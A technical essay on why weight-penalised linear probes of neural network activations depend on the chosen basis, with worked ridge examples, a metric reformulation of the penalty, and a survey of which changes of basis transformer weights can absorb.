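# How regularised linear probes depend on the basis of the features

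## Linear probes, weight penalties and changes of basis

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether the network encodes a concept, such as whether a sentence is true or where a city is. Researchers usually penalise large weights when fitting the probe, because the unpenalised fit tends to be unstable. The penalty also makes the fitted probe depend on the coordinate system, or basis, used to represent the activity, even when two bases carry the same information.

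Rescaling one coordinate can change a regularised probe's predictions. Suppose a network produces the pairs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) for four inputs, and the probe has to predict their sum, so the labels are 2, 0, 0 and −2. A ridge probe (a linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights) with penalty strength 1 gives each coordinate a weight of 0.5. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 for every input loses no information, because dividing by 10 recovers the original values. But a ridge probe trained on the rescaled pairs with the same penalty strength gives the first coordinate a weight of about 0.099 and the second 0.5, equivalent to 0.99 and 0.5 in the original units. A fifth input, (1, −1.5) in the original units, scores −0.25 with the first probe and +0.24 with the second. If a positive score means that the concept is present, the two probes disagree about this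 input, although only the scale of one coordinate has changed.

### How researchers train a probe

A neural network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An activation is the vector h of d numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input. Language models compute one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers training a probe must use the vector for one token, often the last, or average the vectors for several. The linear probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) use the average. That work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

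To train a probe, the researcher runs n labelled inputs through the network, stores the activations, and fits a weight vector w and an intercept b so that the score wᵀh + b predicts the label. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network's weights. The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, in which Alain and Bengio (2016) compared their classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice slightly further back, to work from 2015 on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that stand for words.

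### What researchers conclude from it

The most common conclusion from a probe is that the network represents the property, which researchers infer when the probe does well on held-out examples. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, finds this inference behind claims about places, dates, emotions and pain. Belinkov also quotes several researchers who took a probe's poor performance as a sign that the information was missing or unusable. Belinkov mainly cautions that a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information, a problem that would remain even if the choice of basis made no difference.

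Other conclusions are about differences between layers. Alain and Bengio trained probes at different depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that the validation error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) fits a penalised probe at every layer of several Gemma 3 language models and reports the best layer for each. For the smallest model, this is layer 8 of 26, where the probe has an AUROC of 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) picks the layer at which a form of ridge regression best predicts joint angles from images.

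A third kind of conclusion is about the weight vector itself. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, look for a direction in the activations of LLaMA-2 models that separates true statements from false ones, and then test whether moving activations along it changes the models' answers. Such conclusions depend much more on the exact vector than conclusions about accuracy do, and some researchers avoid penalised probes for this purpose. The main analysis in *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) uses ordinary regression for the vectors that steer a chemistry model, and uses ridge regression as a check on predictive performance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) leaves a logistic probe out of its main evaluation, on the ground that the features behind the probe's output are not well defined without a fixed penalty strength.

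Finally, a researcher may look at which entries of w are large and conclude that the corresponding neurons carry the concept. Marks and Tegmark note that early work looked for features in single neurons, whereas later work allows for combinations of them. Of the four conclusions, this one depends most on the choice of basis, because the basis defines the coordinates.

### The penalised losses

Take the features and the label as centred, meaning that the researcher has subtracted their training means. The covariance matrix C is then the average of hhᵀ over the n examples, and the vector c, the covariance of the activations with the label y, is the average of hy. A ridge probe minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty:

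(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − wᵀhᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ, the penalty strength, is a positive number that the researcher chooses. Setting the gradient to zero gives (C + λI)w = c, where I is the identity matrix, and so

w = (C + λI)⁻¹c.

In the opening example, C is the identity and c is (1, 1), which gives the weights of 0.5. Textbooks differ by a factor of n in how they scale λ. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, sums the squared errors, while the formula above averages them, so the book's λ must be n times as large to give the same fit.

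The penalty does not apply to the intercept. If it did, adding a constant to every label would change the weights as well as the intercept. For ridge, centring the features and labels then removes the intercept from the problem, because its best value is the mean of the centred labels, which is zero.

For yes-or-no concepts most studies use penalised logistic regression. With labels of +1 and −1 it minimises

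(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(wᵀhᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

which has no closed-form solution, so a numerical solver has to find w and b. Software often asks for the inverse of the strength and calls it C, a different quantity from the covariance matrix. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), on models of brain-imaging data, uses both kinds of probe: logistic regression for classification and ridge for continuous targets. For ridge it tries ten strengths, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁵, and keeps the one with the lowest error on validation data.

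The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations, because the formula adds λ to their variances. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) settles on λ = 1 for its deception probes, using activations rescaled to unit variance in every coordinate. On raw activations, the same λ could be a heavy penalty or a negligible one.

Ridge regression is much older than probing. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, developed an idea that Hoerl had published in 1962 for industrial data with strongly correlated predictors. In such data, some eigenvalues of the predictors' correlation matrix (the variances along its principal axes) are close to zero. The expected squared distance between the least-squares coefficients and the true ones is proportional to the sum of the reciprocals of these eigenvalues, so a single tiny eigenvalue can make the estimate very inaccurate. Ridge regression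 adds a small constant to the matrix's diagonal, which keeps every eigenvalue at least that large. This introduces some bias, but Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive constant always gives a smaller expected squared error than least squares does. They also assumed predictors in correlation form, each with the same variance, so ridge regression had a conventional choice of scale from the beginning. Ding attributes this convention to "an obvious problem" with the ridge estimator, which is that it is not invariant to linear transformations of the predictors.

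Probes need a penalty more than regressions did in 1970, and can rarely do without one. Hoerl and Kennard considered ten to twenty coefficients fairly ordinary. The language-model activations that Barenholtz analyses have between 2048 and 4096 coordinates, while labelled sets can be very small. One set of sentences about pain and other states has 200 entries, and one of Marks and Tegmark's sets of true and false statements has 354. With fewer examples than coordinates, C has no inverse, and infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data equally well. Usually some of them fit perfectly even if the labels are random, and Alain and Bengio warn that probe measurements would be meaningless in that case. Unpenalised logistic regression has a different problem. If a plane separates the two classes, larger weights always lower the loss, so no finite solution exists. With any λ above zero, both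 losses have exactly one minimising w (provided, for the logistic loss, that both classes occur in the data).

### Changing the basis

A change of basis replaces every activation h by h' = Ah, where A is an invertible d × d matrix. In the opening example, A is the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1. Another A turns (h₁, h₂) into the sum and difference (h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂), from which we can recover the original pair. The network's computation need not change, because a following linear layer can absorb the inverse of A and produce the same output as before, as Cain (2026) points out in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. Adding a constant vector to all activations does not harm the probe, because the free intercept compensates for it.

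Weights from two bases are in different units, so comparing them entry by entry reveals little. To compare them, we can rewrite one in the other's basis. A probe w' fitted in the new basis gives the score w'ᵀAh, which equals (Aᵀw')ᵀh. The pulled-back probe u = Aᵀw' therefore gives the same scores on the old activations h as w' gives on the new activations Ah. In the example, w' = (0.099, 0.5) gives u = (0.99, 0.5), which can be compared directly with the original w = (0.5, 0.5).

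A fitting method is basis-independent if every input gets the same score whichever basis the researcher runs the method in. For linear probes, this means that u equals w wherever the data determine the weights. Harris (2019), in *Characterizing the invariances of learning algorithms using category theory*, gives this requirement a general form and shows that least squares meets it for every invertible A, as long as the training examples span the whole space. The four examples above span the space, and setting λ to zero gives w = (1, 1) in the old basis and w' = (0.1, 1) in the new one, which pulls back to (1, 1). Harris shows that ridge fails the requirement using one example with a single coordinate b and the label 1. The fitted weight is b/(b² + λ). Multiplying b by k should divide the weight by k, but ridge gives bk/(b²k² + λ), and for a general k the two agree only if λ is zero.

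The problem arises because the same scores carry different penalties in the two bases. Scoring inputs by h₁ + h₂ takes the weights (1, 1) in the old basis, with a squared norm of 2, and (0.1, 1) in the new one, with a squared norm of 1.01. Ridge therefore shrinks the stretched coordinate's contribution far less in the new basis. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, make a related point about hard limits on which probes are allowed. The set of all linear probes contains the same scores in every basis, but if a researcher allows only some of them, a property can look accessible in one basis and inaccessible in another. A weight penalty has a milder version of this effect, even though it doesn't rule out any probe.

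Some changes of basis do not change the ridge probe's scores. In the example, rotating and reflecting the axes so that the new coordinates are (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2 gives w' ≈ (0.71, 0). This is (0.5, 0.5) in the original coordinates, the same as the original probe. The invariance group of a method is the set of all matrices A that leave its scores unchanged. For ridge, it contains the matrix for this rotation and reflection but not the stretch by 10.

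### Coefficients, scores and conclusions

"The probe changed" can mean that its coefficients changed, that its scores changed, or that the researcher would now draw a different conclusion. In the rotated basis, the weights must change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.71, 0) for every input to keep its score. Someone who uses the weights to judge which coordinates carry the concept would conclude that both carry it equally in the original basis, but that the first carries all of it in the rotated basis. Each conclusion is correct for its own basis, but neither describes a property of the concept that holds in every basis.

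When a change of basis does change the scores, its effect on the evaluation depends on the metric. If the new coordinates are the plain sum and difference, without division by √2, the ridge probe's weights become (0.67, 0.67) when expressed in the original coordinates, and every score grows by a third in magnitude. The signs and ranking of the scores stay the same, so accuracy at a threshold of zero and AUROC don't change. But R², the share of the label's variance that the probe accounts for, rises from 0.75 to 0.89 on the four training examples. The stretch by 10 also changes the ranking: the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which both scored zero, now score 0.49 and −0.49.

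On real data, the conclusion may well hold after a change of basis. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of models for electrical recordings of the brain, fits penalised logistic probes to one frozen set of features twice, once raw and once with every coordinate standardised, so the probes receive the same information in two bases. The paper reports that the findings it was checking persist. It selects the penalty strength from seven candidates using validation data, and all 840 fits converged, so solver failure is unlikely to explain the agreement.

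Choosing λ separately in each basis presumably helps, but it cannot in general undo a change of basis. Recovering the original probe after the stretch by 10 would require a penalty strength of 100 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second, but ridge applies the same λ to both.

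## Why a network's activations have no unique basis

If a change of basis replaces the activations h with Ah, a linear layer that follows them can compensate by replacing its weight matrix W with WA⁻¹, because WA⁻¹Ah = Wh. In the opening example, dividing the first column of W by 10 would offset the stretch by 10. No test of the network's outputs could then distinguish the two bases.

Cain tried this on two small trained networks. The first was a two-layer network for Digits, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Cain multiplied its hidden activations on the test images by an invertible matrix and the final classifier's weights by the inverse. Every prediction stayed the same, and no output score changed by more than about 0.000015, which is rounding error. But the cosine similarity between two activations (the cosine of the angle between them) changed by 0.13 on average.

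Cain also compared each activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change of basis, and found an average Jaccard overlap (the number of neighbours in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of 0.72. This means that about 8.4 of the ten neighbours stayed the same, so only about 16% changed. Cain reads the overlap as roughly 28% changing, which is too high.

The second network was a small convolutional classifier with 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The predictions again agreed completely and the neighbour overlap was again 0.72, while the mean change in cosine similarity was 0.05. Cain then varied the matrix's condition number, which is the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. At a condition number of 1, the matrix only rotates or reflects, and the cosine similarities did not change. At a condition number of 20, they changed by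 0.08 on average, the overlap fell to 0.63, and 37% of inputs had a different nearest neighbour.

The predictions have to stay the same because of the algebra, so that part of the experiment mostly checks the code. The changes in geometry are more informative, but they come from a small preprint that measured only one layer in each of two small networks. Cain also didn't train any probes. A ridge probe also depends on lengths and angles, so it should change too, but we can't tell from these measurements by how much.

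### What equal outputs imply about the activations

Any invertible A leaves the outputs unchanged. Lee and Kondor prove that, conversely, if two networks always give the same outputs, their final-layer activations can differ only by an invertible linear map.

Let two networks have final activations h(x) and h'(x) for an input x, both with d coordinates, and let W and W' be the readout matrices that turn these activations into output scores. The theorem assumes that the vectors h(x) span the whole d-dimensional space, that W and W' both have rank d, and that W'h'(x) = Wh(x) for every input. The networks need not have anything else in common. Under these assumptions, there is exactly one invertible matrix A with h'(x) = Ah(x) for every x, and W' = WA⁻¹.

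To prove this, take a matrix L with LW' = I, which exists because W' has rank d. Multiplying the assumption by L gives h'(x) = LWh(x), so we can take A = LW. Putting this back into the assumption gives W'Ah(x) = Wh(x) for every x, and since the vectors h(x) span the space, W'A = W. If A had rank below d, W would too, so A is invertible and W' = WA⁻¹. Any matrix that maps every h(x) to h'(x) agrees with A on a spanning set, so it equals A.

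A language model uses a softmax to turn scores into probabilities, exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to all the scores for an input doesn't change the probabilities, so W' may also differ from WA⁻¹ by one vector added to every row. The activations still differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the differences between the rows of each readout matrix span the space. If the readout has biases, the activations can also shift by a constant, which makes no difference to a probe with a free intercept.

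Lee and Kondor also cover networks whose scores agree only approximately. If the mean squared difference between the scores is at most ε², some linear map takes the first network's activations to the second's with a mean squared error of at most ε²/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the second network's readout matrix. The guarantee is weak when σ is small, which means that the matrix maps some unit vector close to zero.

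*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives an earlier result of this kind. It covers models that give an answer y to an input x a probability proportional to exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)), where f(x) is the final activation and g(y) is a vector for the answer. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form. Dividing the probabilities of two answers cancels the normalising constant, and the logarithm of the ratio is (g(y₁) − g(y₂))ᵀf(x), which is linear in f(x). If two models give the same probabilities, these log-ratios are equal. With d linearly independent differences g(y₁) − g(y₂), where d is the dimension of f(x), one can solve for one model's activations as a linear function of the other's.

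This takes at least d + 1 possible answers. A language model's vocabulary is usually large enough, but a classifier with ten classes, like both of Cain's, has enough only if its last hidden layer has at most nine coordinates. In a wider layer, the outputs constrain the activations even less, because changes along directions that the readout multiplies by zero don't affect the outputs.

No two trained models give exactly the same probabilities. Roeder and colleagues therefore trained two word-embedding models with two-dimensional representations on the same corpus. The representations looked different, but a fitted linear map brought one close to the other. Their experiments suggest that the match improves with more data, larger networks and longer training. The result gives no reason to treat either basis as the true one. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*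 (2024) points out that the result relates two learned representations to each other, not to the real variables behind the data.

Both theorems are about the last layer, whereas many probes use earlier ones. Lee and Kondor accept that the relation between two models' middle layers may be only approximate, or not linear at all. In their transfer experiments, they trained probes for five safety-related concepts, such as toxicity, on Qwen-2.5-7B, and used unlabelled texts to fit a linear map from Mistral-7B's activations to the directions that the Qwen probes use. Probes from layer 14 of Qwen reached a mean AUROC of 0.855 at layer 16 of Mistral (both layers are halfway through their networks), while probes from layer 7 reached only 0.593. This is some indirect evidence that linear maps relate the middle layers of quite different models to some extent, at least along the directions that these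 probes use.

### Which probes exist and which one the fit selects

The family of linear probes is closed under changes of basis, so it can produce the same scores in every basis. Lee and Kondor conclude that researchers should choose a family with this property.

Few other families of functions are closed under shifts and invertible linear maps of the activations. Lee and Kondor prove that a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions with this property consists of either the zero function alone or all polynomials up to some degree. Closure under shifts implies that the derivatives of every member also belong to the family, so every member is a sum of products of polynomials and exponentials. Closure under stretching rules out the exponentials, since stretching one by different amounts produces infinitely many linearly independent functions. Invertible maps of one polynomial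 of the highest degree generate all the others of that degree, and differentiating them gives the lower degrees. Linear probes with an intercept are the case of degree 1. Families of probes that use only a few chosen coordinates or products of coordinates are not closed. For example, replacing h₁ with h₁ + h₂ turns h₁² into h₁² + 2h₁h₂ + h₂².

But closure only determines which scores are available. Fitting the probe still means selecting one, and with a ridge penalty the selection depends on the basis, as in the opening example. If the researcher set a hard limit on the norm of the weights instead, even the family would no longer be closed. With a limit of 1.2, the score h₁ + h₂ from the opening example is unavailable in the original basis, where its weights have norm 1.41, but available after the stretch by 10, where the norm is 1.005.

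Lee and Kondor fitted a quadratic probe to synthetic activations with 64 coordinates and rewrote it algebraically for 20 random changes of basis. The scores matched to within about 10⁻¹¹. A probe restricted to the same 50 quadratic terms in the new basis failed, with an R² of −18.3. In another experiment, they carried linear ridge probes between four equivalent versions of the same synthetic activations, and R² stayed at 0.853. Converting a fitted probe in this way confirms that its family is closed under changes of basis, but it doesn't show which probe a new fit would select.

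Lee and Kondor took 29 coordinates derived from the activations of Pythia-70m, a small language model, changed their basis at random 20 times, and retrained every probe each time. The linear probes had a mean AUROC of 0.969, with a standard deviation across bases of 0.0008. The standard deviation was 0.004 for full quadratic probes and 0.19 for small neural networks.

This is good evidence that the basis sometimes hardly matters for accuracy. But it's a fairly easy case, because a weight penalty probably has much less influence on the fit with only 29 coordinates than with all 512 of the model's activations. A stable AUROC also doesn't rule out changes in the weights or the sizes of the scores.

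### The freedom in each part of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps one vector per token, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLPs are small two-layer networks. Both take normalised copies of the residual stream as input and add their outputs back to it.

The same architecture can produce Ah instead of h only if the weights before h can absorb A and the weights after it can absorb A⁻¹. If a matrix V produces h, then AV produces Ah for any invertible A. If a nonlinear step produces h, most choices of A would need an extra matrix multiplication that the original network doesn't have. For example, the weights of the final readout can undo any invertible A, which is all that Lee and Kondor's theorem requires, but the normalisation just before the readout can't produce every Ah.

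| Activations | Changes of basis that the weights can absorb | Can one direction stretch more than another? |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors of an attention head | Any invertible map | Yes, without restriction |
| Query and key vectors with rotary encoding | Rotation and scaling within each pair of coordinates | Yes, between pairs |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations, reflections and one common scale | No |
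| Output of RMSNorm | Among others, a separate scale for each coordinate | Yes |
| MLP neurons with ReLU | Reordering and a positive scale for each neuron | Yes, between neurons |

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token, all linear functions of its input. The inner products of queries and keys determine how much weight each token gets. The head averages the value vectors with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix W. If we multiply every value vector by an invertible matrix A, the average is multiplied by A too, so replacing W with WA⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged.

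Queries and keys have the same freedom in the basic design, because (Aq)ᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹k = qᵀk for any invertible matrix A. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that, for almost all weights, these maps combined with reordering the heads are the only changes that preserve an attention layer's function.

Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which restricts this freedom. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotations come between the query and key in their dot product, so A cancels only if it commutes with all of them. Tran and colleagues find that this leaves one rotation and one scale for each pair. A head with 128 coordinates then has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. Rotary encoding doesn't affect the value vectors, so they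 keep their full freedom. When several query heads share one key and value head, they must all use the same map.

In the residual stream, normalisation limits which changes of basis leave the network's output unchanged. RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. That scale can be folded into the next weight matrix, which leaves only the division. A rotation doesn't change the root mean square, so rotating a vector before normalising it gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. Every matrix that takes its input from the stream can then absorb the inverse rotation, and every matrix that adds to the stream can absorb the rotation. Multiplying the whole stream by one factor also changes nothing, because the factor cancels in the division (apart from the effect of a tiny constant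 that implementations add for numerical stability). But stretching one direction changes the root mean square by a different factor for each input, which no fixed matrix can undo. LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so the rotation has to preserve the direction in which all coordinates are equal.

The rotation in the previous section left the ridge probe's scores unchanged, so most of the freedom in choosing a basis for the residual stream does not affect a ridge probe. Scaling all the features by a common factor does affect it, but only as a different λ would.

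At the output of RMSNorm, however, moving the learned scale into the next matrix rescales each coordinate of the activations by a separate factor, without changing the model's output. Two researchers who probe the same model at this point, one with the scale in place and one without, face the same situation as in the opening example.

The neurons in an MLP can also be rescaled without changing the network's output if they use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying a neuron's input by a positive c multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change. Many newer models instead use SwiGLU, where each neuron's value is the product of a nonlinear gate and a linear factor. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that the linear factor can be rescaled in the same way as long as the gate stays fixed.

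Engineers already use some of these freedoms. *GaugeQuant* (2026) looks for rotations that make a language model easier to run in low numerical precision, where a few unusually large coordinates (outliers) cause problems. The weights can fully absorb a rotation between value and output, but not one before the second matrix of an MLP, because a nonlinearity separates that matrix from the first. The paper leaves the queries and keys unrotated, arguing that rotary encoding allows too few rotations to suppress the outliers. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) states more generally that the linear parts of attention allow continuous changes of basis, and that the nonlinear and normalisation layers around them usually reduce this freedom.

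### The objection that a trained network has only one basis

One could object that the lack of a unique basis is irrelevant, because a checkpoint (one saved set of trained weights) has one actual basis and a researcher who trains a probe on it never encounters the equivalent networks.

That basis is not arbitrary either. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more natural units than mixtures of them. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, so training would go differently in rotated coordinates. The outliers that *GaugeQuant* tries to suppress are probably a sign of such effects, since a few coordinates would be unlikely to stand out so much in a randomly rotated basis.

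The variances may also carry information. If the directions that matter most to the network's computation have large variance, then it is sensible that ridge shrinks them least in the original basis. Changing the basis would lose that information.

I would take this objection seriously for some uses of probes and not for others.

 

A monitor that runs on a single checkpoint can largely take that checkpoint's basis as given, because the probe only has to work there. But Lee and Kondor argue that fixing the checkpoint does not make its coordinates part of the information that the activations carry. If the same information would look present in one basis and absent in another, a claim that the network represents a concept is partly about the coordinates. Claims about a type of model face a further difficulty, because separate training runs can end in different bases, as happened with the two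 word-embedding models of Roeder and colleagues.

Some optimisers favour particular bases, which narrows the freedom in the choice of basis but does not remove it. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) shows that if the initial weights within an attention head are rotated, gradient descent with momentum follows the rotated path to the rotated solution. If the random initial weights favour no direction, the final basis inside a head is therefore determined only up to a rotation. Adam breaks this symmetry, for the reason above, but it applies the same rule to every weight, so the symmetry under reordering neurons or heads remains.

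A stretch that multiplies a head's query weights by c and divides its key weights by c preserves the function, but *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that the two gradients then scale in opposite directions. In the original units, the next step of plain gradient descent changes the query weights by 1/c² times as much as before and the key weights by c² times as much, so the two networks stop being equivalent as soon as training continues. Weight decay, which penalises the network's own squared weights during training, also favours particular scales. Of all the equivalent pairs of value and output matrices for a head, the one with the smallest sum of squares is unique up to a rotation. Training therefore gives these activations a particular scale, which depends on settings such as the initial weights and the strength of weight decay as well as on the function that the network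 learned.

The strength of the argument from variance depends on where the activations come from. A direction's effect on the computation depends on both its variance and the weights that multiply it. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 and dividing its weights by 10 makes its variance a hundred times larger but leaves the computation unchanged. Value vectors, normalised activations and MLP neurons can be rescaled this way, so variance alone is a poor guide to importance there. The argument is stronger in the residual stream, because the symmetries in the table only rotate the stream or rescale all of it, which preserves the ratios between the variances along its principal axes. Even there, a later matrix may have large weights for a direction with little variance, so whether variance tracks importance in practice is an empirical question.

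None of this applies to the changes of basis that researchers make themselves. Someone who standardises the activations, or rescales them along their principal axes, stretches the activations of a fixed checkpoint after training has ended. The network has one basis, but the probe is trained in whichever basis the researcher gives the fitting software, and the penalty applies to the probe's weights in that basis.

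## How a ridge probe changes when the basis changes

The formula for the weights shows why least squares without a penalty is basis-independent when C is invertible. Replacing h by h' = Ah turns the covariance matrix C into ACAᵀ and the vector c into Ac. Least squares in the new basis gives

w' = (ACAᵀ)⁻¹Ac = (Aᵀ)⁻¹C⁻¹c,

so the pulled-back probe u = Aᵀw' is C⁻¹c, the same as in the old basis.

*Fitted value shrinkage* (Ham and Rothman, 2023) gives a geometric proof. Let H be the matrix whose rows are the activations of the n training examples. Least squares projects the vector of training labels onto the column space of H, which contains every vector of training scores that a linear probe can produce. The basis change replaces H with HAᵀ, which has the same column space, so the projection is the same. This proof works even if C has no inverse, but then it only covers the training examples,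 because weight vectors that produce the same projected scores can give different scores to other inputs.

The lowest training loss doesn't change either. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, calculate it for a least-squares probe that predicts which of K equally common classes an input belongs to. Each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If B is the covariance matrix of the class means, the lowest loss is

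1/2 − 1/(2K) − tr(C⁻¹B)/(2K),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries (a pseudoinverse replaces C⁻¹ if C has no inverse). A change of basis turns C⁻¹B into (Aᵀ)⁻¹C⁻¹BAᵀ, which has the same trace.

Xu and Liu also state the invariance for a loss with a penalty on the squared weights, but for that loss it holds only if the penalty strength is zero. In the opening example, the lowest penalised loss is 1 in the original basis and about 0.51 after the stretch by 10. Xu and Liu's experiments use penalised probes, with a strength chosen from 97 candidates, so the exact result doesn't apply to those probes.

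### The penalty in the old basis

Suppose that a researcher fits a ridge probe w' to the activations Ah. The squared errors depend on w' only through the scores, and the pulled-back probe u = Aᵀw' gives the same scores on h. If we substitute w' = (Aᵀ)⁻¹u, the errors take the same form as in the old basis, but the penalty becomes

λ‖w'‖² = λuᵀA⁻¹(Aᵀ)⁻¹u = λuᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹u.

Changing the basis is therefore equivalent to keeping the old one and replacing the penalty λ‖u‖² with λuᵀMu, where M = (AᵀA)⁻¹. The matrix M is a metric, meaning that it determines which weight vectors count as large. Setting the gradient to zero gives (C + λM)u = c, and so

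u = (C + λM)⁻¹c.

If M is the identity, this is the original ridge probe w. For the stretch by 10, M is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 1. That is why the first weight was 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99 in the original units and the second stayed at 0.5.

Quadratic penalties with a general matrix date back to the introduction of ridge regression. *A Compound Logistic Regression Model for Binary Responses* (2026) credits them to Hoerl and Kennard and notes that the matrix is usually the identity. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) also derives ridge regression with an unspecified matrix, which may contain zeros so that the intercept is not penalised.

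A change of penalty can also be expressed as a change of basis. *Structured penalties for functional linear models* (2011) uses a transformation due to Eldén that absorbs a general penalty into the features, so that ordinary ridge regression on the new features gives the same fit. If M = LᵀL for an invertible matrix L, the new features are (Lᵀ)⁻¹h. Every metric corresponds to a basis that is unique up to a rotation or reflection, and a researcher who picks a basis for a ridge probe also picks a metric.

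We can also think of the metric as an assumption about the weights. *Better prediction by use of co-data* (2014) states that the ridge fit is the most probable weight vector if the weights have independent normal priors with mean zero and variance proportional to 1/λ. Putting this prior on w' gives u a prior covariance proportional to AᵀA. Fitting after the stretch by 10 is like assuming, before seeing any labels, that the first weight is typically ten times as large as the second.

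Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that refitting a probe with the ordinary penalty in new coordinates changes the prior. To keep the old probe, the researcher would have to penalise w'ᵀAAᵀw' instead of ‖w'‖². Jin and colleagues compare ways of removing a concept from activations, some of which involve another basis. They fit all the probes in one set of standardised coordinates with one penalty strength, so that differences between the probes can't come from the penalty. The results still depend on that choice of coordinates.

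### When the scores stay the same

The two probes satisfy (C + λM)u = c and (C + λI)w = c. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

u − w = −λ(C + λM)⁻¹(M − I)w.

For a given dataset and a positive λ, the probes are therefore equal exactly when Mw = w. This can happen by chance, as it would if the labels in the opening example depended only on the second coordinate. Then w would have no weight on the first coordinate, and stretching that coordinate by a factor of 10 would not change the probe.

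The probes agree on every dataset only if Mw = w for every vector w, because suitable labels can produce any w. M is therefore the identity and AᵀA = I, so A can only rotate or reflect the activations.

If A multiplies every coordinate by the same number a, then M = I/a², and the only effect is to replace λ with λ/a². In the opening example, taking the plain sum and difference combines a rotation and reflection with a stretch by √2 in every direction, so it only halves the penalty strength. A researcher who chooses λ on validation data can undo a common scale factor, as long as the candidates include the right value.

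### A shear that brings in an unrelated feature

Stretching the features along the coordinate axes changes how much ridge shrinks each weight. A shear, which adds a multiple of one coordinate to another, can also make the probe use a feature unrelated to the concept.

Suppose h₁ and h₂ are independent, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The label, also 1 or −1, equals h₁ for 80% of inputs and is unrelated to h₂. With enough data, C is the identity and c = (0.6, 0). For λ = 1, the ridge probe is w = (0.3, 0), which correctly gives h₂ no weight.

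Now let the new coordinates be h'₁ = h₁ and h'₂ = h₁ + h₂. Their variances are 1 and 2, their covariance is 1, and each has a covariance of 0.6 with the label. The ridge equations are

2w'₁ + w'₂ = 0.6
w'₁ + 3w'₂ = 0.6

and their solution is w' = (0.24, 0.12). The score is 0.24h₁ + 0.12(h₁ + h₂), so the pulled-back probe is u = (0.36, 0.12). It has a positive weight on the unrelated feature and points about 18 degrees away from the original probe.

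The metric shows why. Here

AᵀA = [2, 1; 1, 1] and M = [1, −1; −1, 2],

with semicolons between rows, so the penalty in the old basis is u₁² − 2u₁u₂ + 2u₂². Giving h₂ a small positive weight u₂ adds only u₂² to the mean squared error, while the term −2u₁u₂ lowers the penalty by more than that. The probe uses h₂ because doing so makes the weights cheaper, not because h₂ helps to predict the label.

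The correlation between score and label falls from 0.6 to 0.57, but R² rises from 0.27 to 0.288 because the penalty shrinks the scores less in the new basis. Accuracy at a threshold of zero stays at 80%, since h₂ is never large enough to change the sign of a score. An unusual input with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = −4 would score 0.3 with the original probe and −0.12 with the new one.

The difference vanishes as λ goes to zero. For any λ, the pulled-back probe is proportional to (1 + 2λ, λ):

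| λ | Probe from the original basis | Probe from the sheared basis, pulled back | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.300, 0) | (0.360, 0.120) | 18.4° |
| 0.1 | (0.545, 0) | (0.550, 0.046) | 4.8° |
| 0.01 | (0.594, 0) | (0.594, 0.006) | 0.6° |

Both probes approach the least-squares solution (0.6, 0).

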